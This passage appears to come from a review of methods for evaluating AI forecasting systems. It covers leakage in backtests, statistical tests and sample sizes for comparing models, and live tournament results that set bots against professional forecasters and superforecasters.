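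Most of GPT-4's success on those studies must therefore have been reconstruction. This evidence is more convincing than steady accuracy on later events, because researchers asked the same kind of people about a world that GPT-4's training text described. Unpublished studies could still be easier or harder to predict than published ones, so the comparison can't completely rule out that memory helped with the published ones.

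Many survey experiments also resemble earlier ones, so a model that has read ten studies of similar arguments can make a good guess about an eleventh, even if its results were withheld. The correlation doesn't show errors of size, because it would be 1 even if GPT-4 had predicted exactly twice the true effect every time. In the *Nature* version, GPT-4 consistently overestimated the effects. In a second collection, of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but still similar to those of expert forecasters.

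This approach is hard to use for elections or wars because their outcomes become public almost immediately. It works better for company records, medical files or experiments, if the tester can be sure that nobody posted the results and that the model's developer did not buy the data.

### What the score shows without a comparison

Suppose a model correctly answers 85 of 100 questions about events after its true cutoff. This score directly measures how often it answers such questions correctly without any memory of the outcome. It doesn't show which kind of reconstruction produced the answers. If always predicting no change would get 82 of the same questions right, the model may be doing little more than that, and its score is weak evidence that it can anticipate change.

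Now suppose the same model gets 93 of 100 earlier questions right, and a memory-free model gets 83. If both are equally good at reconstruction, the tested model recalled (0.93 − 0.83) ÷ (1 − 0.83), or about 59 percent, of the answers. If the tested model is the stronger forecaster and would have reconstructed 88 percent correctly, it recalled only about 42 percent. The tester usually can't tell which of the 93 right answers were memories. She can be sure only when an answer contains something that nobody could have worked out beforehand, like the word "COVID-19" in a list of risks supposedly written in 2019.

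## How many later events does a comparison need?

Most comparisons of forecasting models use events from after the models' cutoffs, because earlier events with unpublished results are hard to find. A new model can be tested on only a few months of later events, and a single election can settle dozens of the questions. A test with hundreds of questions may therefore be too small to show which model forecasts better.

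### A window of a few months

A tester comparing several models can use only events from after the latest of their cutoffs.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November 2026, and Fable 5.2's training data ends in June. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a page in a software directory, lists a cutoff of 18 May and a release date of 17 November for that model. A tester comparing the two on 1 December has to start from the later cutoff, the end of June, which leaves 154 days. If she accepts only events from after both releases, she has 14 days. If she wants forecasts made after the cutoff and 90 days ahead, she can use only questions asked in the first 64 of the 154 days, because later ones would not have resolved by 1 December.

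Researchers can easily start counting later events too early when the models they compare have different cutoffs. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) compared four Claude models and two Qwen models on resolved Polymarket questions. They counted a question as post-cutoff if it resolved on or after 30 June 2025, a date based on the earliest Claude cutoff rather than the latest. But they list Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data as running to January 2026. Of the 1,152 questions used to compare it with Sonnet 4.5, only 664 resolved after both models' cutoffs. Sonnet 4.6's training data could have included the answers to most of the others, although Sonnet 4.6 did not score better than Sonnet 4.5 overall.

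A new model can also make much of an existing test unusable. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with a January cutoff, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), so by 1 September a tester had 213 days of events for it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 that day with training data that ran through June, so a comparison of the two models could use only the last 63 days. The tester would have to rescore Fable 5 on those days alone. Fable 5's knowledge would also be five months older than Fable 5.1's.

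Paleka and colleagues argue that the window is narrowing, because developers release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster. If companies updated their models continuously, backtesting might become impossible. The latest releases don't all fit this trend. Fable 5.2 kept Fable 5.1's June cutoff, so events from July onwards remained usable, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 183 days after its cutoff, compared with 131 for GPT-6 Astra. But whenever a developer trains on newer text, some of the old test events become unusable.

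### Testing the average difference

Suppose model A has an average Brier score of 0.18 and model B has 0.20. The standard way to check whether this gap could be luck is the *Diebold–Mariano test* of 1995. For each question, the tester calculates the difference in loss:

d = (A's probability − outcome)² − (B's probability − outcome)²

If A gave the mayor an 80 percent chance, B gave 70 percent and the mayor won, d is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. The test statistic is

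DM = average of d ÷ standard error of that average

If the models are equally accurate, DM varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1, so it falls beyond ±1.96 only 5 percent of the time. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) notes that the test works with any strictly proper score (one that rewards honest probabilities), such as the Brier score.

Using the same questions for both models makes the comparison much more precise. A surprising election result worsens both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared effect. If each model's loss has variance σ² and the two losses have correlation c, the variance of their difference d is 2σ²(1 − c). Among the Claude models that Li, Li and Cong tested, the average correlation on the later questions was 0.75. Comparing two such models on the same 400 questions is therefore about as precise as testing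 each on a separate set of 1,600.

The standard error is simple to calculate when the questions are independent. Economic forecasts often overlap in time, however. Twelve-month forecasts made in January and February share eleven months, so one shock spoils both. The usual formula therefore adds the covariances between nearby forecasts:

standard error² = (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … + 2γₕ₋₁) ÷ n

Here n is the number of forecasts, h is how many steps ahead they look, γ₀ is the variance of d, and γ₁ is the covariance between each d and the next. With few forecasts, this formula makes the test too quick to find a difference. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses a correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, which multiplies DM by

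√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) ÷ n]

With 24 monthly forecasts, each made twelve months ahead, the factor is 0.52. A DM statistic of 3 appears decisive, but multiplying it by this factor gives 1.56, which is not significant.

A small DM does not show that two forecasters are equally good. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two sets of neural networks with a rule that predicts tomorrow's S&P 500 will equal today's. Over 966 test days, the rule had slightly smaller errors than both sets, but the DM values were only 1.35 and 1.15. The paper concludes that the test period was too short to reveal a difference.

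### What 400 questions can detect

The intervals that Li, Li and Cong report for pairs of Claude models imply that d has a standard deviation of about 0.13 to 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and 400 independent questions, the standard error is 0.15 ÷ √400 = 0.0075. For a tester to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.021, and the difference between two leading models can be that small or smaller. The same rule gives the detection limits in Zhang and Stadie's leakage tests.

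Now suppose the 400 questions come in 40 groups of ten, and each group depends on one event. If the values of d within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The standard error rises to 0.0075 × √3.7 = 0.0144, and the smallest detectable difference rises to about 0.040. The 400 questions provide only as much information as about 108 independent ones, so the *effective sample size* is about 108.

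The table shows how many questions a tester needs under the same assumptions.

| True difference in Brier score | Independent questions | Questions in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 110 | 408 |
| 0.02 | 441 | 1,632 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 | 6,527 |
| 0.005 | 7,056 | 26,107 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. The last column also assumes that every additional ten questions concern a new event. If the tester instead writes 4,000 questions about the same 40 events, the smallest detectable difference falls only from 0.040 to 0.037, and no number of questions would bring it below 0.036. A language model can write thousands of questions in an afternoon, so the number of separate events limits the test much more than the number of questions.

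### One election, many questions

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about 2025, such as whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depended on who won the presidential election that November. A model that favoured the eventual winner would have scored better on all of those questions.

The correlation of 0.3 is between the differences in the models' losses, not between the outcomes. If two models gave the same probabilities on every question that depended on the election, the result could not show which was better, no matter how many questions it settled. Correlated outcomes matter when one model's forecasts favored a particular result more than the other's did.

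Correlation between questions may explain Li, Li and Cong's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1, by 0.009, with a 95 percent interval from 0.001 to 0.017. They calculated the interval by resampling individual questions, which treats the questions as independent. If the questions came in groups of ten, a correlation of just 0.03 within each group would widen the interval enough to include zero.

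In their results by subject, Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.1 on 34 questions about geopolitics, scoring 0.229 against 0.102. Those questions and another 64 about politics account for about half of the total difference, although they make up less than 7 percent of the test. A handful of events may have settled many of them, so the evidence that the newer model is worse is weak.

### Betting everything on one result

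Correlated questions also reward overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues show this with a hidden fair coin. Every question in the test has a two-thirds chance of "yes" if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails.

An honest forecaster who doesn't know how the coin landed answers 50 percent to every question. A gambler assumes it landed heads and answers 67 percent. Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic score, but the Brier score gives the same pattern.

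| Forecaster | Expected score if heads | Expected score if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (50%) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Gambler (67%) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |

The gambler forecasts worse on average but still wins a long test about half the time. If a second gambler bets on tails, one of the two will almost always beat the honest forecaster.

The Diebold–Mariano test does not prevent this if the tester treats the questions as independent. With 400 questions and a coin that landed heads, the gambler's expected lead is 0.028 and the calculated standard error is about 0.008, so DM is about 3.5 in the gambler's favor. The tester would conclude that the gambler is clearly better, even though the 400 questions amount to one coin toss.

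Some people do gamble like this, including the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, whom Paleka and colleagues quote as saying he had tried to maximize his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. They think it is unclear whether language models do the same, because the models' answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But a model can get a high score by luck without gambling on purpose. If a tester compares thirty models with different leanings, the top scorer is likely to be one whose leanings happened to match that year's events, and its score will overstate its ability.

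Testing over several separate periods makes such luck less likely to last. With a separate coin for each of three periods, the gambler would win all three about one time in eight. Paleka and colleagues point out that the as-of date has to change too. If the forecasts date from before the 2024 election, questions that resolve in March 2025 and in September 2025 both depend on its result.

### Choosing where the test starts

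A tester who can choose the start of the test period can also find a difference that isn't there. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, studied this for regression models by comparing a simple model with one that had an extra, useless variable. Their test should wrongly favor the larger model 5 percent of the time. When they tried every split between 10 and 90 percent of the data and kept the most favorable, it did so 15 percent of the time. Trying only splits between 80 and 90 percent still raised the error rate above 10 percent.

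False findings were most common with late splits, which leave a short test period. The test was most likely to detect a real improvement with early splits. Hansen and Timmermann also warn that a researcher who tries only one split can still get a false finding, because her choice may follow that of earlier researchers who tried others.

A tester can choose how long a buffer to leave after a language model's training cutoff. Suppose she has five months of independent questions, with the same number each month, and two equally good models. If she tries starting the test in each month and reports the most favorable result, she has about a 14 percent chance of finding a "significant" difference. Doubt about the cutoff is a good reason to start later, but she should choose the buffer before seeing the scores.

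### What the remedies cost

The tester can group questions that share a cause, average d within each group, and calculate the standard error from the 40 group averages. For hourly prices, *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* similarly recommends a single test that uses one combined loss for each day. Grouping keeps the tester from overstating how precise the comparison is, but doesn't make it more precise. Many results that seemed significant will no longer be. She also has to decide which questions share a cause, and no grouping works well for an event like the COVID-19 pandemic, which affected almost everything.

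**Scoring against the crowd.** Subtracting the crowd's Brier score removes much of the effect of difficulty when models have answered different questions. This can matter more than the choice of model. In Li, Li and Cong's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports, a far larger gap than any overall difference between the Claude models. But if both models answered the same questions, the crowd's score cancels out:

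(A − crowd) − (B − crowd) = A − B

The tester then gains nothing and has to drop every question without a crowd forecast. Many of the remaining crowd forecasts may be poor, since more than half of the questions Manifold resolved each month in late 2024 had fewer than twelve forecasters.

**Spreading questions over topics and months** is the only one of these remedies that adds information about two models tested on the same questions. If the 400 questions came in groups of two instead of ten, with the same correlation, the smallest detectable difference would be 0.024 instead of 0.040. But the tester would need 200 separate events instead of 40, and may have to wait months for them. By then, a newer model may have replaced the ones she is testing. A broad average is also less useful to someone who only wants forecasts about, say, elections.

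The tester can write down the start date, the questions, the groups and the score before running any model. This prevents her from picking the best of several splits, but she can't change the plan if she later learns that a cutoff was wrong. She can still report results for other start dates, as long as she reports every one she tries. Li, Li and Cong varied their buffer from 0 to 360 days, and the score on later events stayed between 0.180 and 0.195. In a backtest, the outcomes are already public when she writes her plan, so readers have to trust that she wrote it before looking at them.

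## Do live forecasts confirm what backtests report?

Live forecasts provide a check on backtests because the outcomes don't exist yet, so a model can't have memorized them and a search engine can't return them. In 2024, some backtests suggested that language models could match or beat people, but professional forecasters were clearly ahead in live tournaments. By late 2026, the best AI systems had roughly caught up with the professionals in live tests too.

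### The claims of 2024

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues tested their system on questions that had already been resolved. Li and colleagues, however, list the paper among those that used only events from after the models' cutoffs. Later that year, Phan and colleagues claimed superhuman forecasting. Paleka and colleagues cite both papers among those suggesting that models can rival people, but argue that flaws in such tests may have made the results too optimistic.

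Phan and colleagues' evidence was a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, their system had a Brier score of 0.0934, better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Before a final adjustment, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

That adjustment was *Platt scaling*, which corrects forecasts that are consistently too cautious or too bold. It fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts and their outcomes:

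log-odds of the new forecast = a × log-odds of the old forecast + b

If a is 1.5 and b is 0, a forecast of 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89 percent (odds of 8 to 1). This adjustment is a legitimate way to improve a forecaster, but Phan and colleagues did not apply it to the crowd's forecasts, which might also have improved.

Bosse and others at FutureSearch criticized the claim in a post. According to the Metaculus review, which draws on that post, leakage is plausible because of confusion over the cutoff date and wrong dates in Google's index. Halawi also reported informally that the result did not hold on a different set of questions.

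Even without leakage, the lead of 0.0018 was far too small to distinguish from chance. If the difference between system and crowd varied across questions as much as the difference between the Claude models did in the previous section, a test with 177 independent questions could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.032 or larger.

There was little live evidence at the time. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 test that put 31 prediction-market questions to 12 models within 48 hours of each question opening. The test found no significant difference between the models' combined forecasts and the human crowd's. By the same calculation, a test with 31 questions could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.075 or more, so the models could have been much worse than the crowd without the test showing it.

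### Professionals against bots

Metaculus began a more informative live test in the third quarter of 2024. In its FutureEval tournaments, AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes.

*FutureEval Spring Results* compares professional forecasters with bots in early 2026. Metaculus chose ten professionals for their records on its site and gave them three days to answer each of 99 questions. They could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not influence the choice. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions.

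For a yes/no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

If the bots give an event a 60 percent chance, the professionals give it 70 percent, and it happens, the bots score −15.4. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
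| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The interval in the last row follows from that p-value.

An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. In the summer of 2026, the difference was 0.3 percent. The professionals' lead had almost disappeared, but the interval is wide enough to include a modest advantage for either side. The change from spring to summer could also easily have occurred by chance (p = 0.784).

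Easier questions could also have narrowed the gap, because two teams that are both right and nearly certain get similar scores. But the drop from 20 points to about 1 is large, and the bots had changed a lot by then. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot that ran one prompt on OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best bot of this kind came 18th out of 173, behind systems with more elaborate research and forecasting steps.

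The result applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* projected that simple single-prompt bots would overtake the professionals around June 2027. It also said that professionals had won every comparison so far, though the latest one it included was from mid-2025. The spring results, published in September, made that summary out of date.

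Bots have also done well in an open competition with people. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported in August that they held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. (He works with one of the companies that makes such bots.)

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It regularly releases rounds of 500 questions. Half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute generates the other half, *dataset questions*, from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

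Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round in July 2024, and most of the AI systems have answered later ones. To compare forecasts on different market questions, the institute subtracts the market's own squared error on the day the forecasts were due. The average of these differences is the forecaster's adjusted score, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The leaderboard then converts it to a scale on which higher is better:

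Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C is the market's average squared error on all market questions. In August 2026, C was 0.0769 and the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. These add up to 0.0596, so the superforecasters' index was 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis of equal accuracy. Two xAI systems had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no system had done before.

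These p-values don't prove that the systems are equally good. The institute says that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the ranking may change as more questions resolve. It also says that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes that last caveat its main objection. The company, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, says the institute compared improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and Good Judgment cites a randomized trial in which teams consistently did better than individuals. It also argues that many of the market questions, including the one about July temperatures, are too easy to answer from databases.

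People may forecast better now than in 2024 because they can use AI too, which would make the baseline outdated. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant improved accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. The adjustment for different questions also assumes that market prices were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026.

FutureEval doesn't have these problems, because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same week and can discuss them. Yet the gap has almost closed there too. Good Judgment's July post cited Metaculus's finding that professionals led "by a large margin", but Metaculus had not yet published its 2026 results. The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact ranking on ForecastBench, but not the conclusion that the best systems are close to top human forecasters.

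The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It does not appear to have published results from it by early December.

### The market price in the prompt

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system can do quite well by repeating that price.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Dominus describes this as losing to the price the forecasters were shown, but the adjusted scores are relative to the price on the due date, ten days later. On the 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that copied the price in the prompt would therefore score about 0.008 worse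 than the newer price, and could be among the 442.

Copying the older price is a fairer comparison, and Dominus also calculated that it would earn a Brier Index of 70.9. Three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard (204 of 273) still scored no better than that.

But a count of entries reveals little about the best systems. Cassi's system beat the newer market price by 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters beat that price by 0.017 (p = 0.017), before any correction for the number of tests. Dominus considers it fair to leave out the correction because other people had already singled out these two. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, but the institute singled out Cassi's system because it led the leaderboard. Luck may have helped it get there, so the evidence for it is weaker than the p-value of 0.004 suggests.

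Like Cassi's system, the superforecasters saw the market price. One of them wrote that a price of 36 percent seemed about right. Comparing their scores is therefore fair in this respect, but neither score measures how well they forecast without a market price.

A tester could instead estimate how much information each forecast adds to the price. *Beyond Brier* tried this on 25 ForecastBench rounds and found the estimates too noisy to rank forecasters. Rankings based on random halves of the questions had a reliability of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score.

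Systems can rely on market prices in backtests too. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times backtested an AI system on Federal Reserve interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards and found that it matched the market. By the system's own account, it had relied heavily on trackers of market expectations.

### Economic figures before their release

Economic statistics are hard to use in backtests because models have memorized so many of them, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, avoided this problem by asking for the figures before their release.

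The LiveMacroEval test covers 16 US statistics, including inflation, unemployment and housing starts. For releases between December 2025 and May 2026, four models with web search estimated each figure every hour until its release. The main benchmark was the consensus of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg.

To combine such different statistics, the researchers scored the estimates by how well they predicted the stock market's reaction. Share prices respond to the difference between the released figure and the consensus, and past data show how strongly they respond for each statistic. An estimate above the consensus therefore implies a particular price movement, while the consensus itself implies none. If M is the model's total squared error in predicting these movements and C is the consensus's, then

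score = (C − M) ÷ (C + M)

GPT-5 effectively tied with the consensus. It scored +0.004, which means its squared error was about 0.8 percent smaller. The other three models did worse than the consensus. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second measure of inflation accounted for 87 percent of the average model's shortfall.

A model that copied the consensus would score zero, so matching the consensus is not enough to show independent skill. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying and found no evidence of it. The models also did better than the consensus on production and housing and worse on inflation, which would not happen if they were just copying. Still, most of these statistics come out only once a month, so a few releases could have decided the result, even with thousands of hourly estimates.

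The researchers also let a model keep making estimates for five days after the release of an official figure. Its estimates jumped to that figure, which it could now find online. In a backtest with unfiltered search, the model could look up the official figure for every estimate.

### What a live score measures

A live score measures a whole system, including the model, its search tool, its prompts and any human forecasts it finds. Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three setups in July and August 2026. The model scored −0.080 with a plain prompt, −0.055 with a financial plug-in and +0.020 when run as a team of agents. The team predicted smaller departures from the consensus and got their direction right 54 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the plain prompt.

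Search can matter even more. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that removing search from Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster in a live test multiplied its Brier score by 3.6. If the baseline was the 0.1002 the system scored on 64 live markets in August 2025, its score without search would be about 0.36, considerably worse than answering 50 percent to every question.

ForecastBench comes closer to testing a model's stored knowledge when the institute runs its own baseline models without news. Dominus compared 30 pairs of such runs, with and without the market price. The median Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Always answering 50 percent would score about 50, so the typical baseline model did only slightly better than that on these market questions when it relied only on what it had learned in training. Newer models may do better, but the high live scores of systems like Cassi's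 don't show that those systems can forecast without search or prices.

Live results also arrive late. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days. Metaculus's spring tournament stopped taking questions in April, and Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* reported the results on 2 September 2026. The best bots had mostly used GPT-5.4, and GPT-6 Astra launched six days after the report. Each season also has new questions, so a bot's improvement can only be measured relative to other forecasters.

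### Where the results agree

The clearest disagreement between backtests and live results after 2024 concerned the AIA Forecaster. In a 2025 backtest, Alur and colleagues found it statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on resolved ForecastBench questions, with a Brier score of about 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters (lower is better). On the live leaderboard that October, superforecasters still led the best model, 0.081 to 0.101. The following April, they led the nearest AI system on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index (higher is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

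The backtest may have overstated the AIA Forecaster's accuracy, or the system may have been better than those on the live leaderboard. Its own live test doesn't show which, because it included no superforecasters and, according to Alur and colleagues, 64 markets are too few to distinguish the system from the market consensus. The backtest compared the system with superforecasters on the same questions, but later information could have leaked in. The live leaderboard prevents that kind of leakage but compares forecasts on different questions.

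By late 2026, backtest and live results had converged. In Wang and colleagues' October backtest, leading agents matched the market consensus on 54 Polymarket questions, and the best three did slightly better. That is close to the live ForecastBench result, although 54 questions is again a small sample. In November, Alexander (2026) concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but warned that this may not extend to conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions.

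Even when backtests and live forecasts agree about the best systems, a gain found during development may not last. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a prompt for GPT-4.1 that Metaculus had optimized to match its community's forecasts. The optimized prompt matched them better than the ordinary prompt did, but in a live tournament of about 350 questions it averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the ordinary prompt.

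### The same model on the same questions

The best way to compare live forecasts with backtests would be to run the same model on the same questions both ways. If the weights, prompt and research material stay the same, the two sets of answers will differ only by random variation. The comparison would therefore measure the effect of whatever the tester failed to keep the same, mainly the search results.

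Liptay and colleagues compared live forecasts with a backtest on the same 1,417 questions. Gemini 3.0 Pro forecast them before the outcomes were known, using summaries of research from the live web, and scored 0.138 (lower is better). They later gave the same summaries and prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.129, an improvement of 0.009 (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.016). They attribute the improvement to the newer model being better, which is plausible because its training data ended before the questions opened. But because the model changed, the difference can't measure the effect of backtesting.

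Their other results compare each model's scores with different research. With a simple prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.141 using those summaries and 0.143 when it did its own research in a frozen archive of web pages. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.153 with the summaries and 0.131 with the archive. All four scores come from backtests, and another system wrote the summaries, so Claude's improvement may only mean that it is a better researcher.

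A tester could separate these effects by recording a model's live forecasts, then rerunning the same version with the same prompt and a date-limited search after the questions resolve. If the second set of forecasts is clearly better, the most likely reason is that the search returned later information.
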